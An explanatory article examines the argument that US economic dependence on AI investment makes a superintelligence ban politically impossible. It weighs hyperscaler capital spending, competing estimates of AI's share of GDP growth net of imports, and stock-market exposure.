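# Economic dependence on AI investment as an obstacle to banning superintelligence

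## The argument that AI is too big to ban

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. Several leading AI companies aim to build it, and since October 2025 a campaign has asked governments to prohibit its development. Some opponents of the campaign leave the technology's dangers aside and argue that AI is too big to ban. They say the United States now draws so much of its growth and stock-market wealth from AI investment that no government could afford a ban.

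David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Donald Trump's top adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, put the argument bluntly on 3 May 2026, when he wrote on X that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026) presents the post alongside the latest growth figures. Sacks credited AI with 75% of that growth. In the same post, he conceded that AI polls badly but answered that growth is popular.

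By then Sacks had left the White House job. Trump had made him AI and crypto "czar" in December 2024, and he announced his departure on 26 March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee that can only make recommendations. CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), still called him a top Trump adviser on AI that September.

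In November 2025, while still czar, he warned that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession. "We can't afford to go backwards," he wrote, citing a Wall Street Journal report that AI investment had accounted for nearly half of US growth in the first half of the year. Asianet Newsable, which carried the post, mistakenly printed "GDP" instead of "GDP growth". The difference is very large, since in a year when the economy grows by 2%, half of the growth is 1% of GDP.

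Sacks's November post was about investment, which can fall without any new law if investors lose confidence. His May post was about AI progress as a whole. Neither mentions a ban on superintelligence, so using them to argue against one requires the further assumption that a ban would stop AI progress, or at least the spending. Sacks has also made the general argument to lawmakers, who would vote on a ban. Bove recounts a meeting with lawmakers and technology executives, late in Sacks's time as czar, at which Sacks attacked efforts to slow AI for "all the damage that would do to our economic growth".

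### What the campaign asks for

The *Statement on Superintelligence* is a single sentence from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It is dated 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in place until most scientists agree that developers will keep it safe and under control and the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 71,000 people have signed it, 5,000 of them through a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

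The prohibition could therefore be lifted, though only under demanding conditions, and its supporters do not present it as a halt to AI. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), described the signatories as wanting controllable AI tools for health, energy and education. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, went further, saying, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," and calling it a requirement for adequate safety measures. His reading is generous, since the text's operative word is "prohibition", but it shows how much the signatories' proposal differs from what Sacks attacked.

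How soon a ban would affect products that companies plan to sell depends on how it defines superintelligence. The Statement describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The press release sets a lower bar of "most cognitive tasks". In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) define it in terms of economically relevant fields and admit that no agreed definition exists.

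The demand has since reached Congress. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, called on her colleagues to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The pause would cover the models that companies are preparing now, which a ban on superintelligence alone might not do.

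### What the money buys

To train a model, a developer passes huge amounts of text and other data through a network and adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its output. The largest training runs use many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model is called inference. The numbers stay fixed, and the chips compute an answer to each user request. A superintelligence ban would affect training first and may leave existing models in use.

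The companies' accounts do not separate the two kinds of work. Both are done in data centers, often on the same chips, and the companies report a single figure for capital spending (capex), the money they put into things they will use for years. For AI, that means chips, servers, networking equipment, buildings, cooling and power supply. Alphabet, Google's parent, told investors that about 65% of its technical-infrastructure investment in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking, which generally last six years. The other 35% went on data centers, which have useful lives of seven to forty years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects these remarks from the companies' earnings calls, along with Meta's admission that its Muse model is "very compute-intensive to run". Running a model is called inference, and spending on it would continue under a ban that covered only new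 training.

Four companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, dominate the spending. The industry calls them hyperscalers, for the size of their data centers. Fitzgerald's tally shows how their plans for 2026 grew over the year, in billions of dollars:

| Company | January guidance | July guidance | October guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
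| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The small fall since July came from Microsoft, which blamed third parties for delivering capacity late. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same October range. For 2025, Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) cites Bloomberg's count of $359 billion, so the total has roughly doubled in a year; a decade earlier it was $31 billion. But The News International's *Could a department of AI prevent an ai market crash?* puts the same four companies at roughly $400 billion for 2025, and Capital Economics, a research firm, expects about $800 billion from hyperscalers in 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*.

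The companies have not given spending totals for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined $1 trillion, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market", and Capital Economics also forecasts $1 trillion. Bank of America estimates up to $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Sofokleous10's *What if the AI bubble bursts?* (2026) cites estimates published by the Wall Street Journal of $4.2 trillion by the end of 2029 for the same four firms and Oracle. Some of the future spending is already under contract. Alphabet alone reported $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September.

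These totals are a rough gauge of what AI adds to the US economy. They leave out the chipmakers, power companies and smaller data-center owners that are also investing, but they include spending that has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter, and even the cloud business serves plenty of customers who want ordinary storage and computing. Some of the money also goes abroad. Axios warns against reading a billion dollars of capex as a billion dollars of GDP, since imported chips subtract from the total and a data center may take land and credit that a warehouse would have used. Still, the $650 billion that the four companies were planning in February is unusually large for so few firms. Axios compared it with about $4.3 trillion a year for all US business investment.

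### The argument in five steps

Sacks's posts compress a longer chain of reasoning. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. AI investment supplies a large part of US economic growth.
2. Share indices, pensions and household savers depend on the value of AI companies.
3. A superintelligence ban would cause a large fall in both the investment and the share values.
4. Voters and lawmakers would punish whoever caused that fall.
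5. Therefore no government will enact a ban.

People on both sides of the AI debate accept some version of the first premise. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, grants in *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* that AI-related spending provides much of current growth. The two sides disagree about how much. Sofokleous10 cites a Barclays estimate of 25% of growth over the past year, a third of the share Sacks claimed for a single quarter.

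To support the second premise, defenders can point to the stock market. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, has gained nearly $33 trillion in market value since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, attributes the vast majority of that gain to companies whose futures are tied to AI.

The third premise moves from a fact about the economy to a claim about a law, and there is little direct evidence for it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that AI companies need more time to strengthen oversight and install safeguards, and NDTV described such calls to slow cutting-edge models as an "acute new risk" to markets. In Világgazdaság's *Sötét felhők gyűlnek az MI-felett* (2026), Anthony Saglimbene, a strategist at the financial firm Ameriprise,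 expected that slower AI development would probably mean lower capital spending, and that any slowdown would depress profit expectations across all the connected companies. He was talking about a general slowdown, and he did not estimate the effect of a law that forbids one class of future system and leaves today's models on sale, which is a narrower shock.

A defender of the third premise can answer that share prices reflect what investors expect, so a ban could lower them on the day it passed without removing a single product from the market. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports a similar effect at the end of October 2026, when the four hyperscalers lost $900 billion in market value in one day after publishing their quarterly results, even though Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year. Investors had changed their minds about the return on the spending. If disappointing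 results can do that, a ban on the industry's stated goal could plausibly do more, at least for shareholders who had priced the goal in. It is unclear how many had. Fitzgerald, who tracks how often the companies mention superintelligence on their quarterly earnings calls, counted no mentions by Amazon or Alphabet in October.

The same episode is a problem for the fourth premise, or at least shows that the premise depends on voters having an official to blame. Nobody in government caused the October fall, so voters had no official to punish for it. If a ban caused a fall, they could blame the officials who voted for it. Sacks's case for the premise is the contrast he drew in May between unpopular AI and popular growth. However, in the poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the Statement, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree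 it is safe and controllable. A campaigning organisation ran that poll, but Roussel and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos survey that corroborates it. The headline result doesn't show how much economic loss respondents would accept for a ban, and Sacks offered no evidence on how voters would trade growth against safety.

Even if all four premises are true, the fifth step does not follow. Governments sometimes accept political punishment when the alternative looks worse. "Voters would punish a ban" implies "no government will enact one" only if no political reward for banning, and no political penalty for failing to ban, could ever be as large as that punishment. Without that further premise, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that economic exposure makes a ban politically harder. That conclusion is much easier to defend, but it leaves open how much harder a ban becomes.

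### Costly, politically costly, mistaken

Three claims tend to appear together in this debate. The first is that a ban would reduce the country's output, income or wealth. The second is that the people who enacted it would expect to lose votes, support or office. The third is that a ban would be a mistake. Whether that is true depends on all of the ban's effects, including any disaster it would prevent.

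Allison Schrager, an economist at the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, told CBS News that slowing AI "will mean slower growth", which is only the first claim. The CBS News report says a slower build-out of data centers "might well serve the public interest", so it accepts a cost without calling the policy wrong. Sacks, by contrast, told CBS News in September that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". For someone who sees little danger, a ban has almost no benefit to weigh against its economic cost, so the first claim leads directly to the third. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics and a signatory of the Statement, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, and on that estimate a ban could be worth a recession.

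The size of an economic loss can also be a poor guide to its political consequences, because politicians answer for what voters notice and blame them for. A sudden drop in retirement accounts in the autumn before a vote may end several political careers even if it does little lasting harm, while a loss of growth that builds up over thirty years may be enormous without deciding any election.

Roussel and colleagues distinguish whether a moratorium is desirable from whether it is feasible, and observe that most critics attack its feasibility. The usual objection is that if the United States stops, China will pull ahead. They respond with a game-theoretic model, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, of two states that each choose to race or to pause. The outcome depends on how far one state leads, how much the winner gains, how uncertain the technology is, and how much harm an uncontrolled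 superintelligence would do compared with the benefit of winning safely. When that harm is large enough, pausing is in each state's own interest. They concede that the room for such an outcome looks limited at present.

This model treats each state as a single player with a single set of interests, so it does not cover the too-big-to-ban argument, which depends on the interests of individual politicians. A president or senator facing an election may refuse a ban that would serve the country well. The argument could therefore hold even if the worry about China were completely answered. Proving it would not show whether refusing a ban was wise.

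### Too big to ban and too big to fail

The phrase "too big to ban" echoes "too big to fail", which describes a firm whose collapse would hurt so many others that the government feels forced to rescue it. The collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 is the standard example of how losses spread through a financial system, and some economists now worry that the borrowing behind AI could spread losses in a similar way.

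Some readers misread Sacks's November 2025 post as a case for bailing out AI companies. He replied the next day that he was "puzzled that anyone could interpret this post as supporting a bailout", adding that he had already opposed one and did not believe the industry needed it. Critics of the industry also worry about bailouts. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for help if the AI market collapses.

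A bailout spends public money on firms that are already failing. The too-big-to-ban argument concerns firms that may be in excellent health, and accepting it only requires the government not to pass a law. For a cautious politician, letting a giant firm collapse is dangerous because voters will ask why nobody stopped it, whereas not passing a ban is comfortable for as long as the economy keeps growing and superintelligence does no harm. Sacks can consistently oppose both the bailout and the ban, since in each case he is asking the government to stay out.

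## How much US growth comes from AI investment

Economists' estimates of AI's share of recent US growth range from zero to 92%, although all of them start from the same government accounts. The estimates differ mostly because economists make different choices about which purchases to count as AI and whether to subtract imported equipment. The period also matters, because AI's share can look very large in a quarter when the rest of the economy barely grew.

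### From spending to GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a given period. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the federal agency that compiles the US figure, estimates it each quarter by adding up what buyers spend:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

C is household consumption and G is government purchases. I is investment, which covers equipment, software, buildings and any change in stocks of unsold goods. X is exports and M is imports. Imports are subtracted because the other terms already include them. When a company buys a $3 million server from a factory in Mexico, I and M both rise by $3 million, and US GDP does not change. Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives an everyday example in The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026). If a shop pays $500 for a Chinese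 sofa and sells it for $1,000, US GDP mostly records the $500 difference.

GDP calculations subtract imports of AI equipment, but they also add the same equipment as investment or unsold stock, so the two entries roughly cancel. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) cites an estimate by the Russian analyst firm Eyler that these imports took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter of 2026, and concludes that AI investment is holding the American economy back. The estimate may well be right, but it doesn't support that conclusion because it leaves out the matching addition to GDP.

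A single data center shows what is left after they do. Technology analysts cited by The Spokesman-Review estimate that computer gear accounts for roughly three-quarters of the cost of an AI data center. For a $10 billion project, that is $7.5 billion of equipment. Suppose that $6 billion of it comes from abroad:

| Entry in the accounts | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Building, power supply, cooling and installation | 2.5 |
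| Equipment made in the United States | 1.5 |
| Imported equipment | 6.0 |
| Total investment (I) | +10.0 |
| Imports (M) | −6.0 |
| Change in GDP | +4.0 |

The answer depends heavily on the $6 billion, which is an assumption. If all the equipment came from abroad, GDP would rise by only $2.5 billion, and if half of it did, by $6.25 billion. Even the full $10 billion would be hard to detect in an economy that produces about $31 trillion a year.

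A category's contribution to GDP growth is approximately its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. Consumer spending makes up more than two-thirds of the economy and grew at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026), so it contributed roughly 2.8 percentage points. A small category can contribute almost as much if it grows fast enough. For example, a category that makes up 1% of GDP and doubles in a year adds one percentage point to growth.

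For quarterly data, economists add a second term to the formula to correct for compounding when they convert a quarter's growth into an annual rate. For a category worth 4% of GDP, in a quarter when the economy grows at an annual rate of 4.3%, the correction is less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

AI investment adds to economic growth only while it is rising. If the four hyperscalers spent $730 billion in 2026 and the same amount, after inflation, in 2027, their contribution to growth in 2027 would be zero, although builders and electricians would have just as much work. The contribution can also shrink while spending rises, if the increase is smaller than the previous year's. A rise from about $360–400 billion in 2025 to about $730 billion in 2026 is an increase of at least $330 billion. A further rise to the $1 trillion that Capital Economics forecasts for 2027 would be an increase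 of $270 billion, so the gross contribution to growth would be smaller than in 2026.

### The first quarter of 2026

On 30 April, three days before Sacks wrote his post, BEA published its first estimate of growth in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 2.0%. For his 75% figure to be right, AI must have contributed about 1.5 percentage points of that growth.

In July, three economists on the Federal Reserve Board's staff published a way of checking such claims. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, added up the contributions of software, data-center construction, power facilities, and computers with their peripheral equipment. They then adjusted for trade in computers, peripherals and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their results for the quarter, from which the gross figure follows by addition:

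| First quarter of 2026 | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI-related investment, gross | 1.18 |
| Net imports of computers, peripherals and parts | −0.45 |
| AI-related investment, net | 0.73 |
| GDP growth, as BEA then estimated it | 2.1 |

The net contribution is about a third of growth, less than half the share Sacks claimed. Even the gross contribution, at 56% of growth, is below his figure. Reaching 1.5 points would require ignoring imports and counting more kinds of spending than the Fed economists did. The extra spending could come from the official category "information processing equipment", which analysts often use as a stand-in for AI. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, objects to that category because it includes medical instruments, photocopiers and printers. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (2026), he prefers to count computers, peripherals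 and software.

The one-third figure is also imprecise, and the Fed economists describe their method as a rough picture. The national accounts have no line for AI, so they used whole categories that contain it. These include all business software, even software unrelated to AI, and electrical investment that serves ordinary factories and utilities. Their import adjustment, however, is narrow. Michael Waugh, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed whose research Axios cites, finds that computer hardware makes up only about half of AI-related imports. The rest includes electrical equipment, networking gear and cooling systems. Under the Fed method, an imported transformer in a data center or power facility can count as investment without being subtracted as an import.

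Soto and colleagues also reduce the subtraction to account for consumer purchases. Some imported computers are laptops for households, which the accounts record as consumption, so they should not be subtracted from business investment. The trade tables do not separate the two uses, so the paper scales the trade figures down, using capital goods as a share of capital and consumer goods combined. This is sensible, but it subtracts too little if data centers take a larger share of imported computers than of imported goods in general, which seems likely. The method also leaves out communications equipment and research spending, some of which belongs to AI, and this lowers the net figure. Overall, the choices probably raise the net figure more than they lower it.

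AI's share of a quarter's growth also changes when the growth estimate is revised. BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026) lists the agency's estimates of first-quarter growth as 2.0% in April, 1.6% in May, 2.1% in June and 2.5% in September. The same 1.5 points from AI would have been 75%, 94%, 71% and then 60% of growth. The Fed economists' 0.73 points fall from 35% of growth on the June estimate to 29% on the September one, assuming that the revision didn't change AI's own contribution.

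The Fed economists estimated that AI-related spending contributed 0.75 percentage points to growth in the last quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports, and 0.14 points after. BEA's estimate of growth for that quarter was 0.5% at the time, so AI investment accounted for 150% of growth before subtracting imports and 28% after. Both percentages are arithmetically correct. The first suggests an economy extremely dependent on AI investment, but it is large mainly because total growth was low.

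### Estimates from zero to 92%

The highest figure in circulation comes from Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, who attributed 92% of growth in the first half of 2025 to investment in information processing equipment and software. He did not subtract imports. Any component's share of growth would also have looked unusually large in those months, because businesses were rushing to import goods ahead of new tariffs and measured GDP had shrunk in the first quarter. Rubinton thinks this probably made AI look more important than it was, and that the impression was then hard to correct.

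In *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, Rubinton and Patro (2026) found that investment in hardware, software, research and development, and data centers supplied about 39% of US GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025. Most people who argue that AI has a large effect on growth now cite this estimate. "It's not like AI is propping up the economy," Rubinton told The Spokesman-Review. She stands by the calculation but said 39% is probably the maximum, since not all the software, computers and research had to do with AI.

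*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), by three economists at the Bank of Italy, puts the average for the same nine months at around 20% of growth, about half that share. It counts investment in information processing equipment and software, minus technology imports. Subtracting imports lowers the contribution in the first quarter of 2025 from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The paper's rounded quarterly figures add up to 1.1 points out of 7.5, however, which is closer to 15% of growth. The paper also cites an estimate for the first half of 2025 from Evercore ISI, an investment research firm. That estimate is close to the paper's own when imports are subtracted and 70% when they are not.

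| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Imports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, cited by Knightley | First half of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software | Not subtracted | 92% of growth |
| Bloomberg Economics | First half of 2025 | AI-related capital spending | Subtracted | About 1 point |
| Rubinton and Patro | First nine months of 2025 | Hardware, software, research, data centers | Apparently not subtracted | 39% of growth |
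| Carpinelli and colleagues | First nine months of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software | Subtracted | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points by quarter |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | AI investment | Subtracted | "Basically zero" |
| Politano | 2025 | AI-related spending | Subtracted | 0.2 points of 2.2 |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Software, computers, data centers, power facilities | Computers and parts subtracted | 0.73 points of 2.1 |
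| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers, software, data centers | Computers and chips subtracted | 36% of growth |

Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, told the Atlantic Council, a think tank, that AI investment contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025 (TechRadar, *'Basically zero'*). His colleague Joseph Briggs told The Spokesman-Review that the idea of AI holding up the economy was "a very intuitive story", which may have discouraged people from examining it more closely. Joseph Politano, who writes a newsletter on economic data, also estimates a small contribution of 0.2 percentage points, or about 9% of the year's growth.

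Bloomberg Economics estimated that AI investment added about 1 percentage point to US growth in the first half of 2025, even after subtracting imports (Advisor Perspectives, October 2025). That is more than double the average that Carpinelli and colleagues found for the same two quarters. Both teams had the same imports to subtract, so their results must differ because of what they counted as AI, how they matched imports to investment, or which version of the data they used.

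Price changes make AI investment's contribution harder to estimate, because growth is measured after inflation. Computer prices fell for decades, but in the third quarter of 2026 they rose at an annual rate of 13.1%, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*. Part of the increase in companies' spending on servers therefore reflects higher prices. An economist who adjusts investment with one price index and imports with another can unknowingly add or remove a few tenths of a percentage point from the estimate. Knightley had to choose an index for imported electronics and used US producer prices for electronic components.

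Knightley's estimates are useful because he ran several versions on the same data. He also compared each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, which avoids the large swings in quarterly shares. In the broadest version, which includes all information processing equipment and does not subtract imports, AI investment accounted for 50.2% of growth in the second quarter of 2026. Restricting the count to computers, peripherals and software lowered the share to 44%, and subtracting net imports of computers and semiconductors lowered it to 36%. Knightley suspects that even this is a little high, since some of the spending is on ordinary office technology, and he settles on about a third. In his figures, the choice of categories and the treatment of imports matter about equally, and neither brings the result close to zero or 75%.

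As Politano concedes, economists seldom subtract imports when they calculate a single sector's contribution to growth, so it is reasonable to object to doing so for AI. He defends the exception because so much AI equipment comes from abroad. There is a better defense when assessing the too-big-to-ban argument, which concerns what the United States would lose. If a company never builds a data center, it never imports the servers either, so investment and imports fall together. The direct loss of American output is therefore the net figure, since the gross figure includes work done by people in other countries.

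### What investment figures leave out

A more serious objection to the low estimates is that they leave out the computing a data center sells after it opens, some of which also counts toward GDP. A household's payment for a ChatGPT subscription counts as consumption (C), and a foreign company's payment for time in an American data center counts as exports (X). When an AI company trains a new model on a rented cloud, the cost can be recorded in the accounts as research and development, which is part of investment (I), so the training that a superintelligence ban would stop can itself add a small amount to GDP. But when a car manufacturer buys AI services to run its production line, the purchase doesn't add to GDP directly, because the price of the cars already includes that cost.

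Carpinelli and colleagues estimated AI's contribution to US growth from the output of three industries: computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design. Together, these added 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second. That was about 40% of growth, well above their estimate based on investment net of imports. They warn that the figure overstates AI's role because these industries do much besides AI.

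They expect the services to become as important to GDP as the construction. They base this on one rack of servers, which costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building. Cloud companies rent out such a rack for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, and running it costs about $0.2 million. If the racks are always busy, the yearly revenue is at least as large as the investment.

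Their next assumption, that a large share of the revenue comes from final users and so appears in GDP, is weak. Knightley cites bank data suggesting that only 2–3% of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20–30 a month. Most paying customers appear to be businesses, which buy AI mainly as an input to other goods and services. AI services will probably add to measured growth, but a ban that let existing models stay on sale would not affect most of that revenue.

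The accounts may also be distorted in the other direction. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has them made in Asia. If the chips come back inside imported servers, the value of those imports includes Nvidia's own profit and design work. The accounts should record an offsetting export of services, but Carpinelli and colleagues suspect that they do not fully do so. If that is right, subtracting imports removes some value that was created in the United States.

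None of these estimates accounts for the extra consumer spending that rising share prices encourage, or for other investment that might have happened without the AI boom. Knightley notes that business investment outside technology was lower than a year earlier for six quarters in a row up to the start of 2026.

### The third quarter of 2026

The most recent figures seem at first to support Sacks. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth from July to September at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from the 3.4% BEA announced in October. BEA attributed the revision mainly to investment and consumer spending. Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) linked the stronger investment to the AI buildout and software.

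BEA's first estimate of growth in the third quarter of 2025 was also 4.3% (*Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)*, 2025), which the agency raised to 4.4% the following January. An article that quotes 4.3% for "the third quarter" could mean either year, and the year needs checking because AI spending was very different in the two.

Spending on information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and spending on software grew at 9.6%, according to the first estimate, reported in Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). But imports surged as well. Using revised figures, the economist Menzie Chinn compared investment in computers and software with imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports,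 Revised* (2026), and found that the two were about equal. By that measure, after subtracting imports, AI investment contributed almost nothing to growth in the strongest quarter of the year.

Chinn had reached a similar result in August. In Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), he described the effect of AI spending in recent quarters as "like a wash", except in the second quarter of 2026. That description includes the first quarter, for which the Fed economists found 0.73 points. Both results are defensible, but Chinn's method is almost bound to give a lower answer, while theirs tends to give a higher one. He subtracts semiconductors, which the Fed economists leave out, and makes no allowance for computers that households buy. He also leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, the part of the boom that is most reliably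 American.

Timing may have lowered the measured contribution further in the third quarter. In *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), James Hamilton, who also writes for Econbrowser, noted that the biggest change from the previous quarter was in inventories, the goods companies held but had not sold. An imported server waiting in a warehouse counts as both an import and inventory, but Chinn's sum includes only the import. According to Eyler's analysts, companies were buying solar equipment for data centers early, ahead of a 15% tariff due on 4 December. Some of the quarter's missing contribution may appear later, when the equipment leaves the warehouse.

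Careful estimates of AI investment's share of growth in 2026 range from roughly zero to a little over a third. The Barclays figure of 25% is well within that range. The figure of a third is best read as a high estimate because it includes so much software unrelated to AI, and Sacks's 75% is above the range. The first premise of the too-big-to-ban argument is therefore only partly right. AI investment is probably a substantial source of growth in some quarters, but it is not what keeps the economy growing.

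### Share of growth and share of output

AI investment can account for a third of GDP growth while being a much smaller share of GDP. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, estimates that spending on AI infrastructure was about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. With GDP at around $31 trillion, that is about $250 billion a year.

Epoch adds up three kinds of spending inside the United States: data-center construction, networking equipment and computers. It takes the construction figure from the Census Bureau and estimates networking equipment from the main suppliers' sales. For computers, it extends the 2015–2022 trend and attributes only the spending above it to AI. This excludes most ordinary office computers, but it undercounts AI spending if companies are buying fewer of those computers to pay for AI. Epoch leaves out software. Carpinelli and colleagues include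 all business software along with the equipment, and estimate technology investment at about 4% of GDP in 2025. Their figure is five times Epoch's, mainly because it covers technology investment in general rather than AI alone.

Both figures measure spending relative to GDP without subtracting imports, so they overstate the share of US output that comes from that spending. A CBS News report gave a figure of "20% of GDP", which cannot be right on any of these definitions, because a fifth of US output is more than $6 trillion a year and all US business investment is about $4.3 trillion. Most likely, a share of GDP growth was misreported as a share of GDP, the same mistake that Asianet Newsable made with Sacks's post.

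A category this small can still supply a large part of growth, because annual growth is also small relative to GDP. Suppose that spending on AI infrastructure starts at 0.8% of GDP and grows by 60% in a year. Before subtracting imports, that adds about half a percentage point to GDP growth, or about a quarter of the total in a year of 2% growth. A politician weighing a ban would want to know both the share of growth, which indicates how fast the spending is increasing, and the share of GDP, which indicates how much would be lost directly if it stopped.

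### Where the imported share goes

Spending on imports is excluded from the US figure and counts toward other countries' output instead. Waugh finds that AI-related products made up 23% of all US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023. Eyler's analysts put a similar group of goods at 28% in the third quarter of 2026. Knightley calculates that imports of technology goods tripled in two years to $60 billion a month, while exports rose from $9 billion to $17 billion. The Trump administration has mostly exempted these goods from its broad tariffs, and Politano thinks the boom could not have happened without the exemptions.

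Customs records give a misleading picture of which countries depend on the server trade. Carpinelli and colleagues found that the servers the United States imported in the first three quarters of 2025 came largely from Mexico and Vietnam and were worth almost twice as much as a year earlier. Those countries do much of the assembly, but the most expensive parts come from elsewhere. American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design the processors, and Asian manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, make most of them. A server assembled in Mexico counts as a Mexican export at its full price, even if most of that price paid for chips from Taiwan.

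South Korea also controls much of the supply of memory chips. AI processors need large amounts of very fast memory placed next to them, and Soto and colleagues describe memory as a growing constraint as models get bigger. The Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. The Fed economists recommend Korean export prices for memory as an indicator of the cost of building AI.

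AI chip exports add to GDP in Taiwan and South Korea. A chip exported from Taiwan raises Taiwanese GDP by its price, minus the cost of the imported materials and parts used to make it. If American companies stopped buying, US imports would fall along with investment, which would offset part of the effect on US GDP. Taiwan and South Korea would have no such offset for the value they add themselves, and the same lost order would be larger relative to their much smaller economies. Because the US imports these chips, the argument that AI investment is too big to ban is weaker there and stronger in Taiwan and South Korea.

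A purely American ban would not need these two countries' consent, although it could still reduce their sales. An international ban would be hard to run without them, because a government that wanted to build superintelligence elsewhere would need chips and memory from the same few factories. Negotiators would therefore be asking two of the countries that earn most from AI hardware to help limit demand for it. Their losses would depend on how many of the chips were for training new models and how many were for running models already on sale.

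## Who holds the shares and debt exposed to AI

American savings depend on AI more heavily than American output does. After subtracting imports, AI investment supplied at most about a third of recent growth, but companies on one broad list of AI firms made up almost half the value of the S&P 500 in October 2026. Anyone with an ordinary index fund owns shares in them. The second premise of the too-big-to-ban argument, that indices, pensions and household savers depend on AI companies, is therefore better supported than the first. But the political consequences of a fall in share prices also depend on who bears the losses. A fall would affect a worker with a retirement account differently from a teacher with a guaranteed pension, and it would also affect Norwegian savers, who can't vote in American elections.

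### How an index fund spreads AI exposure

The S&P 500 gives each company an index weight, its share of the total value of the index. The calculation counts only shares that the public can trade:

Weight = (share price × tradable shares) ÷ (the same product, added up over every company in the index)

An index fund holds every company in its index in proportion to market value, so savers have the most money in the most valuable companies. Fees are low because nobody has to choose shares. If Nvidia's share price doubles, the value of the fund's Nvidia holding also doubles, without the saver doing anything. Each company's effect on the fund is its weight multiplied by its price change, so a company with a weight of 6% that falls by 30% reduces the fund's value by 1.8%.

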